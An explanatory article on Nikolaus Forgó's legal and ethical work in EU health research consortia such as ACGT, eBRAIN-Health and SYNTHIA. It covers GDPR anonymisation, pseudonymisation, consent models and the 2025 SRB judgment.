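# Nikolaus Forgó's legal work on health data, medical research and AI in EU projects

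## What does Forgó do in EU medical research projects, and which law applies to them?

Nikolaus Forgó, born in Vienna in 1968, is a professor of IT and intellectual property law who has led the legal and ethical work in European medical research projects since the mid-2000s. He held a chair at Leibniz University Hannover from 2000 to 2017, then moved to the University of Vienna, where he heads the Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law. He was also the Hannover university's data protection officer for four years, according to his CV on the University of Vienna's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Nikolaus Forgó*. He sits on two Austrian advisory bodies, the Data Protection Council and the AI Advisory Board, and the University of Vienna's profile *Nikolaus Forgó* still listed both seats in October 2026. The Data Protection Council names two outside experts itself, and it chose Forgó in 2018 and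 again after the 2019 election, the University of Vienna reported. He joined the AI Advisory Board in December 2023. Its eleven members advise politicians on technical, social and ethical questions about AI, according to Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence. From a Human Perspective*.

### Why a medical consortium needs a legal partner

The EU funds much of its medical research through consortia, groups of universities, hospitals and companies that share one grant for a fixed term. A typical large one, eBRAIN-Health, ran from July 2022 to June 2026. EBRAINS's *eBRAIN-Health*, a page by the organisation that runs the brain-research platform behind the project, lists 21 partners in 13 countries and €12.4 million of EU money, with the Berlin university hospital Charité in the lead. The partners set out to build "digital brain twins", computer models of individual brains for studying dementia.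 This required PET and MRI scans, EEG recordings, behavioural tests and lifestyle surveys from thousands of patients and healthy volunteers. CORDIS's *Des cerveaux virtuels au service de la recherche*, the entry in the EU's project database, also lists genetic data and data from wearable devices.

Hospitals already held much of this material from years of treatment and earlier studies. They had collected it under different national laws and had told patients different things about its use. A hospital that passes on a record without a legal ground is itself liable and can be fined €20 million or more, so a cautious hospital lawyer will tend to refuse. EBRAINS's *From Brain Science to Trusted Digital Health Services* (2026), the project's closing white paper, cites legal and ethical constraints as one reason data on neurodegenerative disease remain scattered and often inaccessible. It also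 argues for long-term investment in the platform, so EBRAINS has some interest in making the obstacle look large. The obstacle is still real, because no neuroscientist in the consortium can tell a hospital in Oslo or Madrid whether it may release its scans, and twenty hospital and university lawyers working separately would probably give several different answers.

The eBRAIN-Health partners came from nine EU states and from Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which added to the legal work. Norway applies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data in the EU since May 2018. Switzerland and the United Kingdom have their own data protection laws, and a transfer of patient data to either country needs a separate ground under the GDPR.

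### What the lawyers do

Forgó's department led the "Ethics & Legal" part of eBRAIN-Health. Lukas Faymann, then on the department's staff, described the work in a talk in Vienna, *Europäische Innovationen in der Demenzbehandlung* (Faymann, 2024). He listed research on the legal and ethical framework, a helpdesk for the other partners, a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment, policy briefs and general oversight of compliance.

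Most of the difficulty lay in what Faymann called "onboarding", when a university hospital wants to bring an existing collection of patient data onto the shared platform. The first questions he named were which legal ground under Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR covers the processing, and how patients can exercise their rights efficiently once their data sit in a system that many institutions use. The lawyers have to answer these questions again for each flow of data, because the answers depend on who sends the data, who receives them, what the hospital told patients when it collected the data, and whether the recipient could identify the patients. For example, a hospital allowed to analyse its own scans may still lack a legal ground for sending them to a company in another country.

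Faymann's list does not include contracts and consent forms, which a consortium of this kind almost always needs. Where several partners decide together how to use the data, Article 26 of the GDPR requires an arrangement that divides the duties among them. Where one partner only stores data or runs computations for another, Article 28 requires a contract that binds it to the other's instructions. Consent forms matter most for patients who join during the project, because consent covers only the uses the form describes, and vague or narrow wording can block research years later. In ACGT, the cancer project Forgó worked on in Hannover, the protection of patients depended heavily on contracts.

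The data management plan records what data the project holds, where, in what format and what will happen to them after the grant ends. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and it lists large-scale use of health data as an example. The assessment must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to the people concerned and set out measures against them. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the project must consult the state supervisory authority before it starts. The Vienna team drew up the assessment for eBRAIN-Health, but the GDPR places the duty on whoever decides why and how the data are processed. A legal partner that drafts the assessment and warns of risks does not take over a hospital's liability, and a hospital that disagrees with the advice can still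 refuse to share its records.

The advice on ethics and AI is more open-ended. At a conference in Helsinki in October 2023, Faymann asked whether the GDPR, the EU's rules on medical devices and its AI Act (then still a draft) together give people enough rights to protect themselves when developers train AI on their data. Alzheimer Europe's *eBRAIN-Health partners present their work on ethics and data privacy at 33AEC* (2023) reports that he suggested stronger accountability, better digital literacy and more frequent checks on products already on the market. His co-speaker, Daphne Lamirel of Alzheimer Europe, drew on a panel of people with dementia, people at risk of it and relatives to argue that such people should help design health AI as well as have access to it. By May 2024, Faymann expected the research platform itself to count as a medical device, which would mean its makers had to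 pass a conformity assessment before putting it on the market.

It is hard to tell how much of this work is Forgó's own. The University of Vienna's *eBRAIN Health* names him as project lead, with two researchers and an administrator under him. The university's *Current projects* names him as lead of 18 of the 20 projects it lists, including projects on food safety and the planning of buildings. Presumably his staff do most of the daily drafting. The project documents are therefore good evidence of what his department does, but his publications are a better guide to what he thinks.

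### His main health projects

The table lists the projects most important to his work on health data. The Vienna list gives titles, dates and staff but does not describe each person's role, so for OPTIMA, PHASE IV AI, COMMUTE, SYNTHIA and AIM-SAFE the last column gives the main legal question raised by the project's subject.

| Project | Dates | Funding | Subject | Legal task or question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
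| ACGT | 2006–2010 | EU, Sixth Framework Programme | Shared clinical and genetic data for cancer trials | Design of a data protection framework |
| p-medicine | 2011–2015 | EU, Seventh Framework Programme | Data and models for personalised medicine | Data protection framework, building on ACGT |
| OPTIMA | Oct 2021 – Sept 2026 | EU and industry, Innovative Medicines Initiative | AI to guide treatment of solid tumours | On what ground may developers reuse cancer patients' records? |
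| eBRAIN-Health | July 2022 – June 2026 | EU, Horizon Europe | Brain data platform and digital twins for dementia research | Lead on ethics and law; helpdesk, impact assessment, data management plan |
| PHASE IV AI | Oct 2023 – Dec 2026 | EU, Horizon Europe | Health data as a service for AI developers | In what form may hospitals' data reach developers? |
| COMMUTE | Dec 2023 – Nov 2027 | EU, Horizon Europe | Mechanisms that link diseases occurring together | May researchers combine data gathered for separate diseases? |
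| SYNTHIA | Sept 2024 – Aug 2029 | EU and industry, Innovative Health Initiative | Artificial patient records for testing health AI | When do artificial records still reveal real patients? |
| AIM-SAFE | June 2026 – May 2030 | EU, Horizon Europe | AI agents that support decisions on medication and cancer treatment | How do data protection and AI rules apply inside a hospital? |

Smart FOX, another health project on a University of Vienna list, is missing from the table because its funding is Austrian, not European.

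AIM-SAFE, the newest project, brings the lawyers closest to patient care. It has 25 institutions in 14 countries and a budget of €16.7 million, according to DS4DH's *AIM-SAFE* (2026), a notice from the Geneva research group that initiated the project. The partners want to build small language models, each for a narrow task such as predicting a harmful drug reaction or suggesting which of an elderly patient's many medicines a doctor could stop. The University of Vienna's *AIM-SAFE* describes a design in which the models run inside each hospital and improve through federated learning. Each hospital trains on its own records and shares what the model has learned without sharing the records themselves.

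eBRAIN-Health also let partners query data at their source. Such designs reduce copying, and with it the number of places from which data can leak. They do not take a project outside data protection law, because the GDPR covers any use of personal data, including a computation that never leaves the hospital's own server. The hospital still needs a legal ground for training the model.

### The law a project has to satisfy

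The GDPR applies only to *personal data*, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Data are *pseudonymised* when a code replaces the patient's identity and a separately kept key can restore it. Data are *anonymous*, and therefore outside the GDPR, when nobody could trace them to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time needed and the technology available.

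The GDPR places duties mainly on the *controller*, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A hospital is the controller of its treatment records. When the partners in a consortium jointly decide what to do with a pool of such records, several of them may become joint controllers, each answerable to the patients. A cloud company that only stores the pool is a *processor* and has lighter duties.

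A controller always needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6, such as the person's consent or a task in the public interest. Article 9 also forbids anyone to process health and genetic data unless a listed exception applies. Three of these exceptions are relevant here: a hospital may process health data to treat the patient, anyone may process it with the patient's explicit consent, and researchers may process it without consent where EU or national law permits this and provides suitable safeguards. Because the research exception depends on national legislation, hospitals in two countries can need different grounds for the same study.

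Two further provisions favour research. Data protection law normally ties data to the purpose for which they were collected, but Article 5(1)(b) treats scientific research as compatible with any original purpose. Researchers may therefore use a diagnostic scan in a later dementia study, provided that an exception to the ban in Article 9 covers the study. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, including using no more data than the study needs and working with pseudonymised or anonymous data wherever these suffice. The same article allows national law to restrict some of the patient's rights, including the right to see the data and the right to object, where exercising them would seriously impair the research. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of a "Digital Omnibus" (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

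### One record, three legal situations

An invented record from a memory clinic contains a 71-year-old woman's name, her insurance number, an MRI scan of her head, an EEG, a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment and a test showing a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

While the clinic treats her, the record is personal data. The clinic is the controller and relies on the exception for medical care, so it doesn't need her consent to keep the file. It must secure the file and show it to her if she asks. If someone steals the file, the clinic must normally notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours.

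Now the clinic wants to contribute to a platform like eBRAIN-Health's. It replaces the patient's name and insurance number with a code and stores the key securely. For the clinic, the record is still personal data, because it can look her up at any time. It needs a ground under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9 for this new use, an impact assessment, a contract with the platform and, as a rule, a notice telling her about the research. If the clinic relied on her consent and she withdraws it, the clinic can use the key to find and remove her record. A research group that holds only the code cannot do that alone, and Article 11 does not oblige it to find out who she is just to answer her request. Her request has to go through the clinic, which helps explain why Faymann put the practical enforcement of patients' rights next to the legal ground.

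Suppose instead that the clinic releases a single statistic showing that 160 of 400 patients with her diagnosis carried the variant. Nobody can identify her from that figure. The clinic may publish it, keep it forever or sell it, and the GDPR gives her no right to object. But the clinic needed a legal ground to compute the figure, because it used her personal data to do so.

Brain researchers can do little with such a statistic. They need her individual scan and gene test, but not her name. If the coded record counts as personal data in their hands, every group that downloads it takes on the duties of a controller or a processor. If it counts as anonymous for them, they have none of those duties, and she has no rights against them under the GDPR. The project's aims limit the choice, because EBRAINS describes a digital twin as a companion to the patient's brain that keeps evolving as new information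 comes in. Adding this year's scan to last year's model requires a link between the two, so someone has to keep the key or an equivalent. Destroying it would prevent further updates to the twin and might still leave her identifiable, because software can reconstruct a face from a detailed head scan, and a long enough stretch of her genome is unique to her.

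## When can researchers treat patients' data as anonymous?

Forgó worked out his answer in ACGT (Advancing Clinico-Genomic Trials on Cancer), whose 25 partners shared about €11.9 million of EU money. They were building a network through which hospitals and laboratories across Europe could search and analyse one another's clinical and genetic data, and they tried it out on two cancers. The breast cancer trial looked for genetic markers that predict whether a tumour will respond to a common class of chemotherapy drugs. The other trial concerned nephroblastoma, a kidney tumour in children. More than 200 hospitals were treating it under the same protocol, according to *Post-genomic clinical trials* (2008), an article by Graf, Desmedt, Forgó and six others.

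The project's lawyers wanted this pool of data to be anonymous because they did not want to rely on consent alone. Claerhout, Forgó and colleagues (2008), in *A Data Protection Framework for Transeuropean genetic research projects*, argued that a precise consent form would not cover methods invented during the project, while a vague one might be invalid. Anonymous data needed no consent, since the 1995 Directive did not apply to them. But a genome is unique to its owner, and cancer researchers could not delete every link to a patient because they had to follow her for years.

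In a Berlin talk, *Requirements for european multicentre trials including genetic data of subjects*, Forgó (2006) reduced the problem to three questions. Are genetic data always personal data? Can coded genetic data count as anonymous for a controller who does not have the key? Whose additional knowledge matters in deciding whether somebody could identify the patient?

Forgó considered genetic data always potentially personal, because anyone who holds a named sample from the same person can match the two. He nevertheless treated them as anonymous where identification would take too much effort. The ACGT lawyers took this standard of *de facto anonymous* data from the German data protection act, under which data counted as anonymous if tracing a record to a person would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The 1995 Directive did not define anonymity, but one of its recitals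 (the explanatory passages before the articles) said that lawyers should consider the means that the controller or "any other person" might reasonably use to identify someone. Claerhout and colleagues conceded that, on this wording, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the patient, which rules out complete anonymity for genetic data.

Forgó regarded coded data as de facto anonymous for a controller without the key. Whether other people's knowledge matters depends, in his view, on what the controller does with the data. The Directive applies to disclosing them but not to storing them.

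### The keys and the contracts

Arning, Forgó and Krügel, in *Verraten unsere Gene zu viel?* (2007), describe the flow of data in most detail. A hospital replaces the patient's name with a code of its own and leaves the key with the treating doctor. While the record is on its way to the project, software from the trusted third party replaces that code with another one, and the third party keeps the new key from the researchers. The data was coded twice because some European hospitals used professional coding software, while others just wrote down the patient's initials. If a research finding affects a patient's treatment, the third party has to undo its own code and then ask the hospital to undo the other, since neither can identify the patient alone.

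Claerhout and colleagues mention only one coding step, with the third party holding the key, which would give that party more power over the patients' identities. Two of the five authors, including Claerhout, worked for Custodix, the Belgian company that made the coding software, so the advice to involve a specialised software supplier came partly from the supplier.

Coding alone could not keep the data anonymous, since a researcher might compare a genome in the project with a named one elsewhere. ACGT therefore needed a body that could sign and enforce contracts, and the project data protection authority filled this role. The lawyers wanted the consortium to set it up as an independent legal entity. Hospitals had to sign a contract with the authority before sending data, and so did every user of the network. The contracts irrevocably banned users from matching genomes this way, and the authority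 could penalise breaches. It was also the central data controller and the single point of contact for patients' complaints, while hospitals and laboratories processed project data only on its behalf. A central authorisation service checked requests for data against the contracts.

As long as all this worked, the lawyers considered the project's data anonymous and did not look for another legal ground. They compared the arrangement to a safety net, because it might not always work. A researcher could get hold of a key, a participant could publish data in a journal in breach of contract, or a partner could send data to an institute outside the project. For such cases the project needed the patient's consent, and it was to ask every patient for it from the start, partly for ethical reasons. If the consent did not cover a use, the authority had to search the applicable national law for a research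 exception, which the 1995 Directive allowed but did not require. The lawyers kept this order of anonymity, consent and national exceptions in their book-length account of 2010. The p-medicine project, which began in 2011, built its own framework on ACGT's.

The lawyers preferred anonymity because consent works poorly for research that nobody foresaw. But if a laboratory sends data outside the project for such a study, the data stop being anonymous, and the consent form probably does not cover the study either. That leaves only national law, which differs from country to country, and a European consortium most wants to avoid those differences.

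### One tumour record, stored and passed on

A hospital in Brussels might treat a 52-year-old woman for breast cancer. Her record would contain her age, the date of her operation, the tumour's grade, her response to chemotherapy and a long stretch of her DNA. A laboratory in Crete would store the record after it had been coded twice.

By Arning and colleagues' reasoning, the Cretan laboratory does not hold personal data, because it does not know the patient's name and has no lawful access to the keys or to a database of named DNA profiles. An insurer in Munich may hold her named profile, but this cannot harm her as long as the insurer never sees the Cretan record.

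The Cretan laboratory then sends the record to a laboratory in Hamburg, outside the project. The Hamburg laboratory, or someone it passes the record to, might hold her named profile and so learn her diagnosis. The Cretan laboratory cannot find out which of its patients have such a profile. Arning and colleagues therefore argue that whenever a laboratory transmits or publishes data, outsiders' knowledge must be considered in deciding whether the data are anonymous, and that the laboratory needs consent or a statutory permission each time. In their example, a gene sequence from an HIV study appears on the internet. Anyone with access to a named profile of the same person, perhaps from a mass saliva test or a life insurance application, could then discover the infection.

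If the Hamburg laboratory belongs to the project, the result is presumably different. Both laboratories then act on behalf of the same controller, so the record does not pass to another controller. This may have been one attraction of having a central controller.

Graf and colleagues wrote that the Directive applies whenever the controller has the link to the patient, whenever he can get it by legal means, or "whenever a third party can establish this link". In ACGT a third party always can, because one holds the key under the project's framework. Taken literally, the rule would mean that the Directive always covers the Cretan laboratory's record, so the laboratory could never treat it as anonymous. Yet the same passage exempts storage and use as long as the laboratory has no legal access to the link.

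Most of the rule still holds under the 2007 reasoning, which treats an outsider's knowledge as harmless if the laboratory cannot lawfully obtain it and the outsider cannot obtain the laboratory's data. The Munich insurer fits well. The trusted third party fits less well, because it works for the project and its software handles the incoming records. The framework also provides a lawful way to trace a patient for treatment. The laboratory might never learn her name this way, because the hospital can contact her. But the project data protection authority is the controller, has contracts with the hospitals, and might well be able to obtain a name through them. The claim that the data are anonymous for the authority therefore looks weak even under the lawyers' own test.

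They also relied on a 2007 opinion of the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities. By their account, the Working Party accepted coded clinical data as anonymous where a project explicitly excludes re-identification and takes suitable technical measures. ACGT met this condition only in part, because it excluded matching but deliberately kept re-identification possible for treatment.

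### The same record under the GDPR

The GDPR kept the reference to "another person" who might identify the patient, so the dispute about whose knowledge counts continued. The EU Court of Justice gave the most important answer so far in a banking case, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had transferred the Spanish Banco Popular to Banco Santander in 2017, at the expense of Banco Popular's shareholders and some of its creditors. It later invited them to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It labelled each comment with a random code and passed 1,104 of them to the auditing company Deloitte, which had no access to the names. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions,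 agreed and argued in court that coded data remain personal for everyone as long as a key exists.

The Court rejected that argument. Coded data are still personal for the body that holds the key, but they may be anonymous for a recipient if it cannot undo the protective measures and those measures actually prevent it from identifying people by other means, such as comparison with other data. Lawyers call this a relative approach because the same record can be personal for one body and anonymous for another. Chiara (2025) reads the judgment this way in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does, and the Court interprets the two definitions alike.

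The woman's record therefore remains personal data for the Brussels hospital, even in coded form. This includes the project's copy, because ACGT's design stored the shared copies in separate databases inside the hospitals.

The Cretan laboratory has a much better case that its data are anonymous than it had under the literal wording of the 1995 Directive. Its data are no longer automatically personal because someone else holds the key, which removes the contradiction in the 2008 article. The Court also ignores a means of identification if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. This is almost exactly the German standard that the ACGT lawyers started from.

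The laboratory's data may still not be anonymous if comparing them with other data could identify a patient. Hübner, Johne and colleagues (2026), in *Was sind anonymisierte Daten?*, apply the judgment to German cancer registries and warn that someone who knows a patient's age, diagnosis and day of operation has a good chance of finding her by filtering the dataset. They recommend replacing dates with the number of days since diagnosis. ACGT's coding software could already calculate such relative dates. K-anonymity is a common measure of the remaining risk. A dataset is k-anonymous if each person in it shares their combination of recognisable traits with at least k − 1 others. With k = 5, a search for the woman from Brussels returns at least five records, and the searcher cannot tell which is hers. However, if all the matching patients have metastases, the searcher learns that she has them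 too.

This method does not work for her DNA, which is unique, so k stays at 1 however coarsely the laboratory rounds her age. Reference profiles are also easier to find than in 2007, because people now upload their DNA to genealogy websites that strangers can search. Whether her genome counts as anonymous in Crete therefore depends almost entirely on who can access it and what they may do with it, as the ACGT lawyers recognised when they relied so heavily on contracts.

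A contract may not be enough. The Court referred to identification "prohibited by law", whereas ACGT's ban on matching was a promise between partners. Hübner and colleagues count binding terms of use among the legal limits on a recipient, and they think a registry may rely on named researchers to keep to them unless it has reason to doubt their reliability. Three of the four authors work at institutions that manage or analyse registry data and would benefit from this reading, and they admit that data protection authorities are often stricter. Their view still seems the more sensible one for a small group of identifiable researchers who face real penalties, though it would be much less convincing for a platform with thousands of users.

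On disclosure, the judgment is very close to Forgó's slide from 2006. The Court of Justice held that data which are anonymous for their holder can become personal when the holder passes them on, if nobody can rule out that the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the person. The data are then personal both for the transfer and for what the recipient does with them. The ACGT rule was stricter, because it required a legal ground for every transmission. Under the judgment, the Cretan laboratory might send the record to Hamburg without one if it could show that nobody there can identify the woman, which would be hard because the record contains a genome.

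The Court sided with the complainants on one point. A controller must tell people who will receive their data when it collects them, and for this duty, whether the data are personal is judged only from the controller's position. The Brussels hospital must therefore tell the woman about recipients such as the laboratory, even if her record is anonymous once it arrives in Crete. Graf and colleagues planned to inform every patient about the use of the data, the safeguards and the risks, but their list of what patients must learn does not include recipients as a separate item.

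The judgment supports the ACGT lawyers' view that anonymity depends on who holds the data and what happens to them next. It gives much less support to their stronger claim that a whole project can regard its database as anonymous. The Court repeated earlier case law that treats data as personal for a controller who has legal means of obtaining the missing information from someone else, and the project data protection authority may be in that position. The Court sent the case back to the lower court, and both sides then withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*, so no judge made a final decision on whether Deloitte could have identified anyone.

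### The proposal to change the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed adding the relative approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a body that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. In the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, the member states kept the existing definition and added text on pseudonymisation instead, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates them on privacy. In mid-November, Turki still described the changes as planned in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026). The existing definition, as the Court of Justice interprets it, therefore applies for now, and a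 project starting today would be unwise to rely on a more generous one.

### Artificial patients in SYNTHIA

Forgó's department now faces this problem with synthetic data in SYNTHIA, a €22.4 million project covering six diseases, including breast cancer, lung cancer and Alzheimer's. The project's partners train AI models on real patient records to generate *synthetic data*, which are records of patients who do not exist, including laboratory values, scans and genomes. *Synthetic Data* (2025), an article in the trade publication ICT&health, claims that such data are not subject to privacy rules and need no consent forms.

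A hospital needs a legal ground for training a model on real patient records, whatever the model produces. According to the Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law's *SYNTHIA*, the Vienna lawyers define the legal bases for processing real patient and trial data, write guidance for the partners and develop a framework for data protection impact assessments. Three researchers and an administrator work on this under Forgó.

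Synthetic data can also be personal data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its breast cancer patients, two of whom are men. If the model produces a record of a 58-year-old man with the same rare mutation and course of treatment as one of them, his colleagues may recognise him. The risk is greatest where the model learns from few patients or reproduces their data too closely. *Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data* (Declerck, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) draws on seven EU projects, including SYNTHIA and PHASE IV AI, and reports that institutions are especially cautious about rare diseases and small groups of patients. The researchers found no harmonised guidance on when synthetic data count as anonymous, so ethics boards decide case by case.

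How much of a record is artificial also matters. Nisevic, Milojevic and Spajic (2025), in *Synthetic data in medicine*, distinguish fully synthetic data from partially synthetic and hybrid data, and conclude that fully synthetic data may not be personal. They add that a hospital that profiles patients with such data can still treat people unfairly. Their paper comes from KU Leuven, and none of them is on the Vienna department's SYNTHIA staff, so it is not evidence of what Forgó or his team think.

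Hübner and colleagues also warn that synthetic data can produce false findings, and they consider such data better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to confirming them. A team that finds a promising pattern in synthetic data will often have to check it in real patient records, and for that it again needs either anonymous data or a legal ground such as consent.

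## When should research need the patient's consent?

In his Berlin talk of 2006, Forgó listed three arguments for always requiring consent and six against. The arguments for were that consent guarantees the patient's autonomy, is part of a fundamental right, and gives the individual the best protection available. The arguments against were that consent is technically difficult, researchers cannot always obtain it, and it makes their work expensive. It may also become obsolete, presumably because research moves on from what the patient agreed to. Finally, it is not always legally required, and it is not always sufficient.

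Difficulty and cost are weak objections to a consent requirement that protects a fundamental right, because most rights cost somebody money. The last objection is more serious, because a patient who signs a form she does not understand, or one too vague to tell her anything, gains very little protection. Forgó answered at the time that the law balances private and public interests through the concept of personal data, so researchers do not need consent once the data are anonymous. But they can rarely be sure that genomic data are anonymous, and ACGT planned to ask every patient for consent anyway.

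### How ACGT meant to ask

Informed consent developed around single studies, in which a doctor explains one experiment and the patient accepts or refuses. This model suits genetic research poorly because nobody can foresee all the later uses of the data. A genome also carries information about relatives, as Graf and colleagues pointed out. If a woman has inherited a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, each of her sisters has about an even chance of carrying it too, but they have not consented to the research. Rak (2024), in *Anonymisation, Pseudonymisation and Secure Processing Environments Relating to the Secondary Use*, argues that relatives could count as people whose data the researchers process, which would give them rights of their own.

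ACGT chose *tiered consent*, in which the patient agrees or refuses separately for each kind of use. A woman in the breast cancer trial might allow the trial and later cancer research in the network, but nothing else. Before signing, she was to learn, among other things, what the project aimed to do and that she was free to refuse.

She could also withdraw, because ACGT's keys could still be used to find her record. By making withdrawal possible, the keys made consent meaningful, although they also weakened the project's claim to anonymity.

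The keys also allowed doctors to tell patients about findings that mattered to their health. A patient could ask what the project held about her, or an investigator who discovered something could initiate the disclosure. Graf and colleagues recommended that patients decide in advance whether they wanted such news, and that they receive counselling with each disclosure. ACGT also planned a website to inform patients in several languages. Which findings were important enough to report remained controversial.

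A later ovarian cancer trial had problems because its consent forms lacked this choice. Its researchers found that patients with inherited BRCA mutations went longer before their cancer progressed, a result that also mattered to the patients' families. But *Communicating BRCA research results to patients enrolled in international clinical trials* reports that nobody had planned for individual results, so patients had never been asked whether they wanted theirs. Local rules and ethical opinions also differed, and the trial's doctors received an overall result to pass on. A tiered consent form can let patients say in advance which results they want. *Whole genome sequencing in (recurrent) glioblastoma* describes one that sorts possible findings into packages, for example by whether a treatment exists, and lets the patient choose among them.

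### A hostile review of the 2010 book

Forgó, Kollek, Arning and two co-authors set out the ethical and legal reasoning at length in their book *Ethical and Legal Requirements of Transnational Genetic Research* (2010). A review published by the British genetics charity Progress Educational Trust ends by advising readers not to waste time or money on the book.

The reviewer, who had collected DNA from families with rare disorders, found the prose turgid, especially in the chapter on ethics. The reviewer also got the impression that no geneticists, clinicians or patient organisations had taken part in the project, and was reminded of the Greek philosophers who debated how many teeth a horse has without opening its mouth. The reviewer thought better of the legal analysis and the discussion of consent models, which settled on "intermediate scope consent". The reviewer thought this was much like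 the older practice of asking families for permission to study their disease and promising to contact them about any other use.

The complaint about clinicians is fair to the book but less fair to the project. Forgó's 2006 slides list a children's cancer department in Saarland and the oncologists of the Jules Bordet Institute in Brussels among the partners in the legal and ethical work, but no patient organisation. The complaint about the prose matters more than it would for most law books, because this one is partly about how to explain research to patients. The reviewer did find the written advice for patients clearer on ACGT's website. Two academic reviewers were much kinder: Roger Brownsword called the book timely and valuable, and Hans Christian Wilms praised it for its complete technical and legal framework.

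### The dispute over the draft GDPR

By 2014 Forgó had spent about eight years on such projects, and he sounded tired of some of it. In *My Health Data*, a talk on the draft GDPR, he called data protection "a weapon of mass destruction" and complained that everybody has an opinion and is willing to blame the lawyer. He said partners underestimate the problems of sharing data when they apply for a grant and overestimate them once the project is running. He had also concluded that neither informed consent nor anonymisation, both of which ACGT had relied on, is a universal solution.

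Forgó's example of bad consent came from an online games shop. Customers who ordered there on 1 April 2010 accepted terms that gave the shop an option on their immortal souls.

The talk compared three drafts of the rule on health research. The European Commission proposed the first in January 2012. Jan Albrecht, vice-chair of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, wrote the second, which was much stricter. Members of Parliament proposed thousands of amendments, including 350 from Albrecht, and in March 2014 Parliament adopted the third draft, a slightly softer version of his. The last row of the table gives the rule that became law in 2016.

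| Text | When may researchers use health data without consent? | Who can allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | Anonymous data would not suffice, and researchers pseudonymise the data properly and keep the key apart | The regulation itself, for the whole EU |
| Albrecht's draft | The research serves "exceptionally high public interests" and could not possibly proceed otherwise | National law, plus prior approval by the supervisory authority |
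| Parliament's version | The research serves a high public interest and could not possibly proceed otherwise | National law |
| Adopted GDPR | The research needs the data, and the law provides proportionate and specific safeguards | EU or national law |

Forgó objected that nobody could tell which research serves a high public interest, or how to decide that a study could not be done any other way. In an invented example, dementia researchers want to compare 20,000 old brain scans with the patients' later diagnoses. They could write to all 20,000 patients, but many will have died, moved or become unable to understand the letter. Parliament's rule, read literally, might still forbid the study because writing to them is possible. A sensible authority in Madrid might allow it while one in Berlin refused, and Forgó expected the 28 member states to reach different answers. He also warned of greater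 liability, including personal liability. A researcher who misjudged the test would have used thousands of medical records unlawfully, so many researchers would presumably not attempt such studies.

These are good objections to a regulation meant to replace 28 national laws with one. But the Commission's draft also had vague tests. Somebody would have had to decide when anonymous data were enough, and researchers could have published personal data only if the patient's interests did not override the reasons for publishing. Its advantage was that the same tests would have applied in every member state.

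Forgó did not propose to abandon consent. He complained that the drafts still failed to support electronic consent, and he suggested a patient portal. Either could make it easier for patients to change their minds and for researchers to contact them again. He published his argument in *International Data Privacy Law* as a peer-reviewed article, *My health data—your research* (Forgó, 2015), which he described in the subtitle as "preliminary thoughts on different values" in the regulation.

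### The case for the stricter rule

Albrecht's reason was that research is less urgent than public health or social protection and so needs no exception of its own. Starkbaum and Felt, in *Negotiating the reuse of health-data*, quote him and observe that he seems to separate research from public health. This separation is hard to defend, because public health authorities depend on research to know which measures work.

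A better argument for Parliament's rule is that coding a record hides the patient's name but gives her no say in what researchers do with it. She may object to a company profiting from her record, or to a particular kind of genetic study, even if nobody ever finds out who she is, and researchers can only know by asking her. Iceland had already had this dispute around 2000, when a national biobank project involving a private company, deCODE Genetics, presumed people's consent unless they objected. Starkbaum and Felt report that the protests made European biobanks more careful to ask first.

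Starkbaum and Felt also analysed 27 public documents in which biobanks, universities, research funders and some patient groups argued for freer reuse of data. These organisations tried to turn a debate about protecting data into one about protecting health. They assumed that patients want researchers to use their data, and said little about keeping patients informed. Some patients did want their data used, and associations for rare diseases supported the research exception because they have so little data to share. The European biobank network argued that repeated requests for consent remind people of their illness. But Starkbaum and Felt selected documents from the research side, so their study cannot show what patients in general preferred.

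Donnelly and McDonagh (2019), in *Health research, consent and the GDPR exemption*, offer a more useful way to decide. Researchers who collect new data from an adult able to make her own decisions should normally ask for her consent, and administrative inconvenience does not excuse them from asking. The case for an exception is strongest in three situations: withdrawals would ruin a study of great public importance, older data collected lawfully would go to waste, or the patient is a child or an adult unable to decide. Many patients in Forgó's projects fit the third situation, since ACGT's kidney tumour trial treated children and eBRAIN-Health studies dementia. But the women in the breast cancer trial were already in contact with their doctors, so this reasoning supports ACGT's decision to ask them.

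### Divergence came anyway

The research lobby largely got what it wanted in the GDPR. EASE's *Health-related data protection* (2016) summarises a comment in *The Lancet* that welcomed the agreed text as favourable to research. Recital 33 also accepts consent to whole areas of research when researchers cannot yet specify the exact purpose. The EU's data protection authorities soon interpreted this narrowly. In their view, researchers must still describe the purpose as well as they can, and may ask for consent again at each new stage.

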